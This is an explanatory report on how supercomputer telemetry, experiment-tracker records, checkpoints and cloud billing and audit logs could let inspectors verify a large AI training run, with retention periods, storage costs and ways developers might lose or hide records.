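New data first enters STREAM, a message system that passes readings to the programs that need them and holds them for a few days. LAKE is a group of databases that staff can search at once. OCEAN stores compressed files for longer studies, and GLACIER is a tape archive.

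How long data stays in each tier depends on its volume and how much it has been processed. Bronze data is raw, with one sensor reading per row. To make silver data, software averages the readings over intervals such as 15 seconds, arranges them by machine and sometimes adds the job records. Gold data is the small final product, such as the numbers plotted in a chart.

| Data | Typical volume | STREAM | LAKE | OCEAN | GLACIER |
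|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze, largest streams | 1 TB a day | 3 days | 1 week | 5 years | Indefinitely |
| Bronze, smaller streams | 10 GB a day | 14 days | 1 month | 5 years | Indefinitely |
| Silver | 1 GB a day | 14 days | 1 year | 5 years | Indefinitely |
| Gold | 10 MB a day | 14 days | 5 years | 5 years | Indefinitely |

The laboratory may put some of the largest raw datasets straight onto tape, because they are of little use until staff have written software to refine them. An inspector who asked for these datasets would have to wait for someone to retrieve and process them.

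Silver data would probably be the most useful to an inspector. At 15-second intervals, a ten-minute interruption in the example run would span about 40 consecutive readings, compared with two or three at five-minute intervals. The job's details might also already be recorded alongside those readings.

"Indefinitely" may also express an intention more than a promise. Adamson and colleagues aimed to keep as much telemetry as possible for the lifetime of the laboratory's systems, and they planned for about 20 petabytes (20,000 terabytes) over five years. They were also looking for fields to purge that were empty or that the staff had no use for.

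### The price of five years

Suppose an agreement required Oak Ridge to keep five years of data as it arrives, without compressing or averaging it. Commercial storage rates give a rough idea of the cost. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists Amazon's 2026 rates for standard storage in the eastern United States as 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for the first 50 terabytes, 2.2 cents for the next 450 and 2.1 cents after that. The table applies those rates to the daily volumes that Shin and colleagues reported. It counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a billion, following the billing rule in AWS's *Amazon S3*.

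| Record | Per day | Five years | Monthly price of storing all five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | 11 MB | 20 GB | $0.43 |
| Building and cooling | 2.5 MB | 5 GB | $0.10 |
| System logs and events | 8.6 GB | 16 TB | $340 |
| Computer power and temperature | 537 GB | 980 TB | $19,700 |
| Storage system | 3.3 TB | 6,000 TB | $118,000 |

Keeping both the job and building records for one of the world's largest supercomputers would cost about 53 cents a month, so no operator could plausibly object to the expense.

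Storing the power and temperature readings would cost about $600,000 over the first five years, by which time the monthly bill would reach its full amount. If the laboratory kept only averaged readings, and these took up 1 gigabyte a day, as is typical of its silver data, the monthly bill after five years would be about $39. The laboratory could also keep all 980 terabytes in Amazon's cheapest archive class, where retrieval is slow but storage costs about a tenth of a cent per gigabyte, or roughly $900 a month in total. Amazon bills for at least 180 days in that class and charges for retrieval, but neither would matter much for records that inspectors seldom opened.

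Storage-system data is by far the most expensive, but an inspector would need very little of it. The inspector could probably find checkpoints the way Lablup's analysts did with only a count of the bytes written each minute.

Documenting the example run would cost much less than documenting all of Frontier. Frontier produces about 56 megabytes of power and temperature readings per server per day. At that rate, the example run's 1,250 servers would produce 6.3 terabytes in 90 days, not far from the 4 terabytes estimated from Lablup's telemetry. Storing that data for five years would cost about $8,000, while the run itself would cost $21.6 million even at $1 per chip-hour.

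These prices leave out the staff who build and run the archive, which may well be the larger expense.

### Making old readings intelligible

Much of the staff's work is finding out what the readings mean. For each dataset they write a data dictionary, which lists what each sensor measures, where it is, how often it reports and how often it fails. With very new hardware, they have sometimes had to find the engineers at the manufacturer who developed the sensor.

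Some of the archive's messages also arrive in a compact code that programs can read only with a separate description of the format. An operator could hand over five years of these messages without the descriptions and truthfully say that it had kept everything. A retention duty would have to cover the descriptions and the data dictionary as well as the readings.

Adamson and colleagues add the server's name and the component's serial number to some of Frontier's readings as they arrive. An inspector could then match an old reading to a physical part without needing a hardware inventory from the same month.

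### A year of readings from Summit

*Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021), a study from the laboratory, analyzes data from all of 2020 on Summit, which had 4,626 servers and 27,756 NVIDIA V100 chips. Each server's management controller reported more than 100 measurements every second. The year's 134 billion rows took up 8.5 terabytes after compression. The history of 938,000 job allocations took up 285 megabytes, and the data from the cooling plant took up 256 megabytes.

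If data volume scales with the number of chips and days, one-second readings for the example run would take up about 750 gigabytes. Rahman and Tajdari's method for detecting disguised training also uses one reading per second, but it would not work unchanged on the Summit data, which covers only power and temperature.

The timestamps are another limitation. Each Summit power reading covered 500 microseconds, but the system timestamped it only when it reached a collection point, on average 2.5 seconds later. Readings from different servers can therefore be a few seconds out of step. This doesn't matter to an inspector looking for ten-minute interruptions, but it means the servers' readings can't be added together to look for the one-second rhythm of training.

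The study also added up the servers' own power readings and compared the totals with readings from meters on the main switchboards, which supply the computer cabinets. The two differed by 11% on average, although they rose and fell together. In a group of 10,000 identical chips, 11% of the power is what 1,100 chips would use.

The servers' readings added up to more than the switchboards recorded, so hidden machines on the same circuits could have narrowed the gap. But the gap was nearly constant. If someone had switched on hidden machines partway through the year, it would have changed, and an inspector with both records could have noticed.

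### OMNI in 2019 and 2026

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California has a similar archive called OMNI. *Collecting, Monitoring, and Analyzing Facility and Systems Data*, by Bautista, Romanus and colleagues, described it in 2019, when it held 522 billion records in 125 terabytes and could take in 25,000 data points a second. It combined job information from Slurm with readings from substations, backup power supplies, rack power units and about 6,200 sensors. The policy was to collect everything and "store it forever", because staff could not know which records they would need for future problems.

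NERSC began collecting the data because it had to send monthly performance figures to the US Department of Energy. Later, when the center was preparing for a new supercomputer, a standard calculation based on equipment specifications indicated that it would need an additional electrical substation. The rules allowed a different calculation for sites with at least a year of measurements. OMNI had those measurements, and they showed that actual power use was 60% of the estimate, so the center didn't build the substation and saved about $2 million.

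*Operating End-to-End HPC Data Center Observability at Scale* (Romanus and Lalli, 2026), a talk by two OMNI engineers, reports that the system was handling "millions of metrics and logs per second" by March 2026. *March 12, 2026 Minutes* (Bates, 2026), a summary of the talk, adds that OMNI still lets the center compare building conditions with computer behavior in one place. At 2 million records a second, OMNI would collect as many records in three days as it held in total in 2019. Keeping everything forever is far more expensive at that rate, and neither account of the talk mentions whether that policy still applies.

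### From public centers to AI companies

A third center, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, also keeps scheduler and machine data together. Lenard (2025), in *Harvesting, Processing, Storing data from HPCM Systems*, lists data stores of about 62, 54 and 7 terabytes, which staff use to investigate failures, report to the Department of Energy and track the Aurora supercomputer's power consumption. But Oak Ridge, NERSC and Argonne all serve the same department, so their similar practices are weak evidence of what other data centers do. A more independent example is Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which has a public dataset that includes job and power records from March 2021 to April 2024.

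Few companies have published comparable accounts. Suman, Chu and Iosup (2026) reviewed published systems of this kind in *Literature study on Operational Data Analytics frameworks in large-scale computing infrastructures* and found that most were at supercomputing centers. Their early searches used the term "HPC" (high-performance computing), which would have favored such centers, so commercial archives may be more common than the review suggests.

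AI companies have many of the same reasons to keep records. Failures cost them money, they have to plan for power and cooling, and they buy new machines often. Meta had 11 months of job records when it studied failures on its research clusters. But a company that trains models on its own chips doesn't have to justify each project to a public sponsor, and it may need less detail about old runs once it has ordered the next generation of hardware.

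The public centers also run different work from AI sites. Summit limited even its largest jobs to 24 hours, so a 90-day training run there would have left at least 90 job records. The centers' job histories are therefore a poorer guide to a frontier laboratory's than their storage costs, which should carry over to AI sites reasonably well because sensors produce readings at much the same rate whatever the chips are computing.

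Access would be harder at a company. Even at Oak Ridge, a request to use the data goes through its owner, cybersecurity staff, lawyers, a board that protects human research subjects, and management. Ott, Shin and Bates asked about 34 attendees at a conference session in November 2025, mostly from supercomputing centers, who could see such data at their sites (*SC25 ODA Birds of a Feather*, 2025). Twenty said operations staff and 16 said management, but only 10 said researchers. Their reasons for not sharing the data included security, fear that outsiders would misread it, and concern about how it might reflect on the center. In some cases, different groups held different parts of the data and no one had the authority to release it all. A company would also have trade secrets to protect.

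Cray, which built NERSC's supercomputers, had only 120 days of data when it was trying to explain a recurring temperature alarm. It asked NERSC for almost a year's worth from OMNI, and engineers used this to find the cause. If a developer kept readings for 120 days, it would lose the last of those from the example run at the end of July 2026, four months after training finished.

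## Experiment trackers, training logs and checkpoints

An experiment tracker is software that stores a training run's settings, progress curves and results, along with the size of the AI model and a list of the data used to train it. Developers use it to compare runs and to notice when one is going wrong. Even an archive as complete as Oak Ridge's would not normally include the model's size or the list of training data. Of all the records a data center produces, those in the tracker come closest to identifying what the developer was training.

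### What a tracker stores for one run

A programmer adds a few lines to the training program so that it reports measurements to the tracker at each step. The most important measurement is usually the loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts its training data. The loss normally falls quickly at first and then slowly for weeks.

Weights & Biases sells one of the main trackers, and its *Overview* lists what the software records automatically and what the programmer has to add.

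| Part of the record | Contents | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Model design, training settings, perhaps a link to the dataset | Only what the programmer chooses to log |
| Progress | Loss and other measurements at each step | The training program supplies the numbers |
| Machines | Processor and chip utilization, network traffic | Utilization is the share of time busy, not the share of peak speed |
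| Printed output | Whatever the program prints while it runs | May be very long |
| Code | Version number, plus any changes not yet saved under that number | May depend on an account setting |
| Saved files | Models or datasets that the developer attaches | Users can delete them separately |

Weights & Biases gives conflicting accounts of how its tracker records code. The *Overview* tells users to turn on code saving in their account, while a help page says the tracker collects the code's version number and repository address whenever a run starts. In either case, the version number is useful only if the developer still has the repository. A link to a dataset is likewise useful only if the developer still has the data, and someone could have changed the files since the run.

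An inspector can use the tracker to estimate a run's computation without any readings from the chips. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Suppose the example run trained a model with 400 billion parameters, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Dividing 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations by six and by 400 billion gives 12.9 trillion tokens. If the tracker recorded half as many tokens, the chips would have reached only 20% utilization instead of 40%, and the inspector would want to know why.

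The rule works well for Llama 3. It gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Meta used slightly more tokens than that and reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For those, the inspector would have to count only the parameters in use, so the settings must describe the model's design as well as its size.

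The tracker may leave out work that the chips repeated after a failure. Weights & Biases accepts measurements only for the current step or the next one, so the repeated steps may not appear twice in the same record. The recorded token count would then be lower than the number of tokens the chips processed. For the example run, the difference would be about 11% if checkpoints were an hour apart.

### Who can delete the record

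With the hosted version of Weights & Biases, the training program first saves its measurements in a local folder and then copies them to the vendor's servers. An inspector could compare the two copies, one of which is outside the developer's control. Customers can also run the software on their own servers, in which case the vendor has no copy.

Users can delete runs from a web page or with a script. They can restore a deleted run for seven days, according to Weights & Biases' *How can I recover deleted runs*. If they chose to delete the attached files too, those files are gone immediately, and restoring the run does not bring them back. On customers' own servers and on dedicated cloud servers, the operator sets how many hours deleted run data are kept. The sample value in Weights & Biases' *Configure environment variables* is 24 hours.

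Weights & Biases' *Delete runs* says that nobody can reuse a run's ID after the run is deleted. A developer therefore could not delete an embarrassing run and upload a cleaner version under the same ID. An inspector who found the original ID in an old job script or printout would have reason to ask what happened to the run.

MLflow is a free tracker that organizations usually run themselves. By default, it stores settings and measurements in a single database file, `mlflow.db`, in the folder where someone started the program. Deleting a run only marks it as deleted. MLflow's *Backend Stores* explains that the data remain until someone runs a separate clean-up command. An inspector should therefore ask for the database file itself, which may still contain runs that the developer believed were gone. However, the file would be easy to lose if it was on a rented server that the developer had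 since returned.

The clean-up command permanently removes deleted runs and their saved files. It does not check whether a user pinned a run or registered its model, according to MLflow's *Command-Line Interface*. A site that runs the command on a schedule could therefore lose the record of an important model if someone deletes its run by mistake.

Google's TensorBoard is mainly a viewer. The training program writes log files to disk, and TensorBoard turns them into charts. Google also ran a free website where users could upload their logs, but it has shut down, according to TensorBoard's release notes.

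| Tracker | Where the record is | Who can delete it | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases, hosted | Vendor's servers and a local folder | The customer's users, or the vendor when the contract ends | Users can restore runs for 7 days |
| Weights & Biases, customer's servers | Customer's servers | The customer | Data stay for the number of hours the customer sets |
| MLflow, default setup | One database file, with large files stored separately | Anyone with access to the server or the file | Data stay until someone runs the clean-up command |
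| MLflow, hosted by Databricks | Databricks' servers | The customer's users | 30 days, according to Databricks in 2024 |
| TensorBoard | Log files on a disk | Anyone who can change the files | No recovery through TensorBoard |

The periods in the table are software settings or vendors' practices, not obligations to keep records, and they start only when someone deletes a run.

Weights & Biases' *Master Service Agreement* (2026) makes customers "solely responsible" for exporting their data before the contract ends. The company then deletes the data "in accordance with its policies", but the agreement sets no deadline. A developer could therefore get rid of the company's copy by letting its subscription lapse. A former customer can also ask for deletion, which the company promises to begin within 30 days. Researchers on free plans have even less protection, because the company can end those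 plans without notice.

The agreement allows Weights & Biases to hand over a customer's confidential information in response to a subpoena or similar order, but the company must first notify the customer, who can contest the order. Inspectors working under an international agreement would probably need a national law that gave their requests the same force. They would also want the vendor to preserve the records during any dispute, since the customer's users could otherwise delete them. (Courts can order companies to preserve data.)

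### When Neptune closed

Neptune, which designed its tracker for teams training large models, is a recent example of a vendor disappearing. On December 3, 2025, it announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy it. More than 60,000 researchers had adopted its software, according to its website, and OpenAI was a customer (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Neptune (2025) gave customers of its hosted service about three months to export their records. It promised not to transfer their content to OpenAI and to delete whatever remained. The service closed on March 6, 2026, a day later than planned. According to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*, the company permanently deleted all the data stored there, including settings, measurements, logs and uploaded files.

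Three months was a fairly short time for customers with large archives, since Neptune warned that exports could "take days to weeks". Its export guide also showed how to leave out chosen fields, so a customer's surviving copy might be incomplete even if the customer wasn't trying to hide anything.

If the developer of the example run had used Neptune's hosted service, it would have had to switch trackers on day 65 of the 90. An inspector who arrived on April 1 would have had to rely on the developer's own export for everything before the switch, and could not have compared it with an original on Neptune's servers. The inspector could still have asked the developer to get its old invoices, which Neptune supplied by email until April 30.

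Customers who ran Neptune on their own servers kept their records. They can use the software while their license is valid, according to Neptune's *FAQ*, but the company withdrew support and the installation files. When a license expires, a customer may still have the database but no convenient way to read it.

In a statement included in Neptune's announcement, OpenAI told Neptune's customers that it planned to integrate the company's tools "deep into our training stack". If OpenAI's records were on the hosted service before the acquisition, an independent company had a copy. OpenAI now owns the tracker and presumably keeps its records itself. A retention duty that applied only to developers would have required Neptune's other customers to export and keep their data, but it would not have preserved the vendor's copy, which is harder for a developer to falsify.

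### Training records that developers have published

A few developers have published records detailed enough to show what an inspector could expect to find. In 2022, Meta released the engineers' logbook for its OPT-175B model. Engineers write a logbook by hand, so it can include their reasons for stopping a run or changing a setting, whereas a tracker records only the change unless someone adds a note.

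Meta published a list of causes for the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training. Faulty chips caused 148, the chips' main memory caused 72, and network switches and cables caused 35, according to Data Center Dynamics. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work, so inspectors are unlikely to find engineers' notes about most of the stops in a modern training run.

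The published figures also contain a mistake. They list the 148 faulty chips as 30.1% of the interruptions, but 148 is 35% of 419. The percentage is probably wrong, since Data Center Dynamics also reports that chips and their memory caused more than half of the interruptions. Outsiders can't confirm this or match the interruptions to job records or power readings, because Meta published totals by cause rather than the date and cause of each interruption.

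The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, has published much more. It released its Olmo 3 models along with the training logs, all the intermediate checkpoints, the code and the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also lists how long each stage of training the 32-billion-parameter model took on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. The chip-hours below follow from those figures.

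| Stage | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, first part | 512 | 9.5 | 117,000 |
| Main training, second part | 1,024 | 35 | 860,000 |
| Training on selected data, in two parallel runs | 1,024 | 1.5 | 37,000 |
| Training on long documents | 1,024 | 1 | 25,000 |
| Training to reason and follow instructions | Up to 1,024 | 9 | Up to 221,000 |
| Total | | 56 | Up to 1.26 million |

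Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost of Olmo 3 at $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour. This covers 1.38 million chip-hours because they count the whole cluster for all 56 days. About 117,000 of those chip-hours come from the first 9.5 days, when half of the cluster was reserved for Olmo 3 but not used in the main training. An inspector who relied on the cost estimate would attribute that time to the model. With the logs, the inspector could find out whether those chips were idle or doing other work.

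An inspector can also use this record to calculate utilization, which job records don't include. The main training used 5.5 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six it took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. In 977,000 chip-hours, H100s running at full 16-bit speed could have performed 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Average utilization was therefore about 30%, including the time lost to crashes. An inspector with similar records for the example run could calculate its utilization instead of assuming 40%.

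Ettinger and colleagues also report that the two parallel runs produced separate versions of the model, which the team then merged. In the last stage, the team repeated each kind of training several times with different settings. An inspector might find dozens of runs in the tracker for one released model, and the abandoned ones would account for some of the chip-hours.

Marin, another open project, shows how irregular a real run can be. Its team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Google's TPU chips, at first using capacity that Google could take back at any time. When that capacity became scarce, the team moved to an older type of chip, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). When the team had three groups of chips, it reduced the number of text sequences in each step from 8,192 to 7,680, which is divisible by three. It went back to 8,192 after the move,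 as Marin's retrospective explains. An inspector could check changes like these against the cloud company's records.

After about 70,000 steps, or roughly 2.3 trillion tokens, Marin's loss began to spike persistently. The team had already posted the loss curve online. They solved the problem by changing the model's design, according to a public report that Marin keeps on Weights & Biases. Such details make a record harder to fake, because a forger would have to invent spikes, restarts and design changes that agreed with the job records, the power readings and the saved models.

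Even in public projects, Weights & Biases shows the code version and the command that started the run only to project members. Marin's readers lose little because Marin publishes its code separately, but an inspector should ask for access as a project member.

### Signing the record as it is made

All these records depend on the developer's honesty. Common training platforms, such as Google Colab and Amazon's SageMaker, give outsiders no way to verify which data, code or settings a developer used, according to *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026).

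Vandendriessche and colleagues built a prototype platform that runs the training and writes the record. For each input and output file, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After training, it signs a list of the hashes with a digital key that only the platform holds. In tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorized changes to the files and added almost nothing to the training time.

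The drawback is that users can't run their own code. The prototype accepts only approved programs for simple tasks such as sorting images into categories, while frontier laboratories write and constantly modify their own training software. Special hardware that isolates a program from the operator might eventually loosen this restriction. An inspector would also have to trust whoever runs the platform, so a developer's own signing system would prove only that nobody had changed the record since the developer signed it. That would still be useful if the developer had given the hashes to someone else during training.

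### How large checkpoints are and why developers delete them

An inspector can test a checkpoint without relying on the developer's notes. A checkpoint contains the model's parameters at one moment in training. If the developer wants to be able to resume training from it, it also contains the optimizer state, which usually includes two running averages for each parameter. The training program uses these averages to decide how much to change each parameter at the next step.

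In a common setup, a checkpoint stores 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of the two running averages. For the example's 400-billion-parameter model, a full checkpoint would be 5.6 terabytes, and the working copy alone would be 0.8 terabytes. The table uses the same Amazon storage rates as the estimates for Oak Ridge.

| What the developer keeps | Copies | Storage | Price per month |
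|---|---|---|---|
| Final parameters only | 1 | 0.8 TB | $17 |
| Parameters once a day | 90 | 72 TB | $1,500 |
| Full checkpoint once a day | 90 | 504 TB | $10,400 |
| Full checkpoint every hour | 2,160 | 12,100 TB | $237,000 |

Developers save checkpoints far more often than once a day, as the Meta and Solar Open examples showed. Once a newer checkpoint is safely on disk, older ones are of little use for restarting. Keeping all the example run's hourly checkpoints for five years would cost about $14 million, or two-thirds of what the run itself would cost at $1 per chip-hour, so few developers would do it without a reason.

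Saving one full checkpoint a day would cost much less. Storing them for five years would cost about $620,000, or 3% of the cost of the run. In Amazon's cheapest archive class, it would cost about $28,000, plus retrieval charges. These estimates are for a 400-billion-parameter model, and a model ten times larger would need ten times as much storage for each checkpoint.

Some developers keep more checkpoints than they need for restarts. Researchers study old checkpoints to see when a model learned a skill, and engineers may want to go back to a point before a fault. The Solar Open team let its checkpoints accumulate, at a little under 1 terabyte each. The Allen Institute released all of its Olmo 3 checkpoints. Frontier laboratories have not published how many checkpoints they keep or for how long.

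The tracker's record is much smaller than a checkpoint. If each step of the example run processed as many tokens as Marin's did, the run would take about 385,000 steps. A hundred measurements per step, at 16 bytes each, would take up about 600 megabytes, roughly one nine-thousandth the size of a full checkpoint. A developer that deletes its checkpoints to save money therefore has no similar reason to delete the tracker's record.

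### Re-running part of a run

An inspector with a checkpoint could first measure the model's loss on a sample of text and compare it with the value the tracker recorded at that step. A large difference would mean that the checkpoint or the loss curve came from another run, or that the inspector was using the wrong code or text. A match would not show what data the developer had trained the model on. Two servers like those in the example run have enough chip memory to load the 0.8 terabytes of parameters for this test.

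To check the data as well, a verifier has to repeat some of the training. The procedure is:

1. Choose two consecutive checkpoints.
2. Load the first onto trusted machines, with the code and settings from that part of the run.
3. Feed in the same data in the same order, using the original random seed.
4. Train up to the step at which the developer saved the second checkpoint.
5. Compare the result with that checkpoint.

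The two will rarely be identical to the last digit, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The verifier has to decide in advance how much difference to accept. Changing the type of chip, as Marin did, would make the comparison harder for a verifier with only one of the types.

If the first checkpoint is missing, the verifier would have to start from an earlier one, or from the beginning if none had survived. The test is impossible without the training data. At 4 bytes per token, the example's 12.9 trillion tokens would take up about 52 terabytes, less than ten full checkpoints, so storage costs would not be a good reason to delete them. A developer might have other reasons, such as a dispute over the right to use some of the text.

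A verifier needs the version of the code that was used for the chosen part of the run. Marin changed its model's design partway through, so a verifier who used the final code with an early checkpoint would probably get an error or the wrong result. The verifier can avoid this if the tracker recorded the code version for each part and the repository still exists.

The interval between checkpoints determines how much computing the test takes. With daily checkpoints, the verifier has 90 segments to choose from, and repeating one takes 240,000 chip-hours. If the developer lied about the data in nine of them, testing ten at random would catch at least one false segment about 67% of the time and use 11% as much computing as the original run. With hourly checkpoints, there are 2,160 segments, and repeating one takes only 10,000 chip-hours. If a tenth of them were false, testing 44 at random would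 catch at least one 99% of the time and use 2% as much computing as the original run.

Hourly checkpoints therefore take much less computation to test but 24 times as much storage. A developer could save space by keeping only two from each day, an hour apart. But if it knew in advance which hour it would keep, it could train on the declared data during that hour and on anything else for the other 23. A verifier could prevent this by choosing the hour at random after each day ended, but it would have to take part while the run was in progress. For a past run, the verifier would have to use whichever checkpoints the developer had kept, and would need to ask how the developer chose them.

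A successful test confirms the declared work but doesn't rule out other work on the same chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that measuring the energy a repeated segment uses would tighten the limit on hidden work. For a past run, the inspector would also need power readings from the same hours as the surviving checkpoints.

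## Cloud bills, audit logs and purchase records

A developer can delete its checkpoints and tracker files, but if it rented the chips, the cloud company has its own records of the rental, which it needs to bill the developer and settle disputes about the charges. These records contain almost nothing about the model, but an inspector could use them to find out how many chips the developer rented, for how long and at what price.

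### From the meter to the invoice

A large rental normally starts with a contract that sets the capacity, price and dates. Once the customer starts its servers, the cloud company meters them and compiles a usage report, which can list each server separately. The invoice usually gives only the month's charges for each type of service.

Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* says that usage typically appears in a customer's account within 8 to 24 hours, but that charges can change until the fifth day after the billing period ends. If the example run lasted from January 1 to March 31, 2026, an inspector who exported the March charges on April 1 would have only an estimate.

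Customers can label their servers with tags, such as a project name. Microsoft includes a tag in usage data only while the tag is in place and does not add it to older records. A developer therefore could not disguise a past project by changing its tags later, but it could have chosen a misleading tag from the start.

When checking a usage report against an invoice, an inspector should compare quantities before dollars, because the dollar amounts can differ for innocent reasons. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer uses a service in December at $86 per unit, and the price rises to $100 on January 1. For some types of account, the usage data then show the December use at $100 per unit, while the invoice shows $86. The usage data also leave out taxes, support charges and credits. A developer that paid mostly with free credits might have spent little cash on a very large training run.

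### How long usage data last

Microsoft keeps usage and cost data for at least seven years, including data on servers that the customer has since deleted. Its web portal shows only the last 13 months, so a customer who looked there in 2028 might wrongly believe that the example run's data had gone. The customer could still retrieve them through a programming interface, according to Microsoft's announcement of improvements to its exports. However, if a customer switches its subscription to a different type of offer, the costs from before the switch are no longer available.

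Amazon's standard tool covers a shorter period, showing daily and monthly figures for the current month and the previous 13, according to AWS's *Exploring more data for advanced cost analysis*, part of the documentation for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud. The example run's January figures would disappear from the tool at the start of March 2027. AWS's *Configuring multi-year and granular data* explains that customers can turn on up to 38 months of monthly totals. Hourly figures are also optional but go back only 14 days, so on April 1, 2026, they would cover only the last two weeks of the run.

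For a longer detailed history, the customer can have AWS deliver a usage report, broken down by hour and by server, to the customer's own storage, where the customer can also delete it. But AWS must have its own copy of the data, because it offers to fill a new report with up to 36 months of past data if the customer asks its support staff. An inspector could have the developer request a new report instead of relying on the files the developer already has.

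Google Cloud produces its most detailed usage report, which identifies individual machines, only if the customer turns it on. According to Google Cloud's *Set up Cloud Billing data export to BigQuery*, a new export goes back at most to the start of the previous month, and for some storage locations it includes no past data. A developer that first turned it on on April 1, 2026, could get data for March but not for January or February. Google Cloud also offers a version in a common industry format and deletes data from it after two years. Google presumably keeps billing data for longer in its own records, so an inspector with legal authority could ask the company for it.

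These periods are the providers' documented practices and default settings, not obligations to keep records, and the providers could change them. A smaller cloud company that specializes in AI chips may keep its records for a longer or shorter time, and an inspector would have to check its contract or ask the company to find out.

### The log of commands to the cloud

Cloud companies also keep audit logs of customers' commands, such as one to create 1,250 servers. These logs are on from the start, unlike the audit log in a self-managed Kubernetes cluster. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* and Microsoft's *Send Azure Monitor activity log data* say that customers can't alter the entries in either company's log. Google's customers can't turn off the log of administrative commands, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*.

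AWS keeps its log for 90 days. Microsoft deletes entries after 90 days. Google Cloud keeps administrative entries for 400 days, and customers cannot change this period. The table applies these periods to the example run, assuming that the developer created all its servers on January 1 and deleted them on March 31, 2026.

| Provider | Period | Creation command expires | Deletion command expires |
|---|---|---|---|
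| Amazon | 90 days | April 1, 2026 | June 29, 2026 |
| Microsoft | 90 days | April 1, 2026 | June 29, 2026 |
| Google | 400 days | February 5, 2027 | May 5, 2027 |

At Amazon or Microsoft, an inspector who arrived a week after training ended could see who had shut the servers down but not who had started them. In this case the same person or program would probably have done both, but that might not be true of a longer run, with staff coming and going.

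The entries can identify people quite precisely. A sample entry in Microsoft's documentation includes the user's name, email address and network address. Google Cloud also records the caller's email and network addresses, though it hides some of them in certain cases. But the caller that created 1,250 servers was probably a program using its own account, so the inspector would have to find out who controlled that account.

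Google Cloud keeps a separate log of changes that its own systems make, such as adding a machine to a group or removing one. If the developer had let Google replace failed servers automatically, the inspector could use that log to explain why the usage report listed more than 1,250 servers.

A search of Amazon's 90-day log covers only one account and one region (a group of data centers) at a time. The results would look complete to an inspector who did not know about a second account or region.

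Customers can keep their own copies for much longer. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, a feature called a trail sends log files to the customer's storage, where they stay as long as the customer wants. If the customer turns on an integrity check, an inspector can tell whether anyone has changed the files since Amazon delivered them. Amazon also has a searchable long-term store, but CloudKeeper, a company that helps businesses manage cloud costs, reports that it closed to new customers on May 31, 2026. Microsoft lets customers keep a copy for up to 12 years.

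### What ran inside the rented servers

A cloud audit log would show that a developer had rented 1,250 servers, but not that it had started training a model on them. The developer's staff would start training by logging in to the servers or submitting a job to their own copy of Slurm, and neither action is a command to the cloud company. If the developer finished training on day 30 and used the servers for the other 60 days to run an existing model for its customers, the bill and the audit log would look the same as if it had trained for all 90 days.

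Google Cloud's data-access log can record when a program reads or writes data in Google's storage service, so an inspector might be able to see the training program opening its data files and saving checkpoints. But this log can be very large, and Google Cloud leaves it off by default for every service except its BigQuery database. If the customer turns it on, Google Cloud keeps the entries for 30 days by default. It keeps the output of the customer's own programs for the same default period if the customer sends it to Google's logging service.

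The inspector would need the developer's own records for most other evidence of what the chips were doing. If the developer used the cloud company's managed version of Slurm or Kubernetes, the company might also have some scheduling records.

### Who signed the contract

Researchers have proposed making cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing, much as banks must check who opens an account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) traces this idea to Egan and Heim, who argued that the US government should require such checks for advanced AI development. Heim and other colleagues later suggested that cloud companies could also keep records and verify claims for regulators.

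Ansari points out that identity checks are easier for training than for the use of finished models, because training customers tend to be large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs. A company that rented out 10,000 chips for 90 days would know who had signed the contract and would probably have checked whether they could pay, but it might not know who wanted the model. If the customer was a reseller, the cloud company's invoice would name the reseller, and the inspector would need the reseller's own invoices to find the developer. Resellers do have such records. Google Cloud, for example, offers them a separate export of their billing data.

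Copies of the largest contracts may exist outside the two companies that signed them. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article, uses figures from company filings to compare contracts such as those that the data-center company IREN signed with Microsoft and NVIDIA. An inspector could read those filings without asking either party.

### The example run as a bill

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals from specialist AI clouds put the price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The example run's 21.6 million chip-hours would cost $59.2 million at that price, or about $43 million at $2 an hour. If the cloud company billed monthly, the developer would receive three invoices.

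| Month | Server-hours | Chip-hours | Charge at $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 930,000 | 7.44 million | $20.4 million |
| February | 840,000 | 6.72 million | $18.4 million |
| March | 930,000 | 7.44 million | $20.4 million |
| Total | 2.7 million | 21.6 million | $59.2 million |

An hourly usage report with one row per server would have 2.7 million rows, or only about 2.7 gigabytes at one kilobyte per row.

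The bill covers about 4% more chip-hours than the Slurm records, which leave out the time between restarts. A much larger gap would suggest that the developer had rented chips that its job records did not include. The bill is a useful check on those records because the cloud company has no reason to leave chips off it.

An invoice that gives only an amount of money is much harder to interpret, because prices for the same chip vary widely, even within a year. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists prepaid capacity at Amazon for $5.97.

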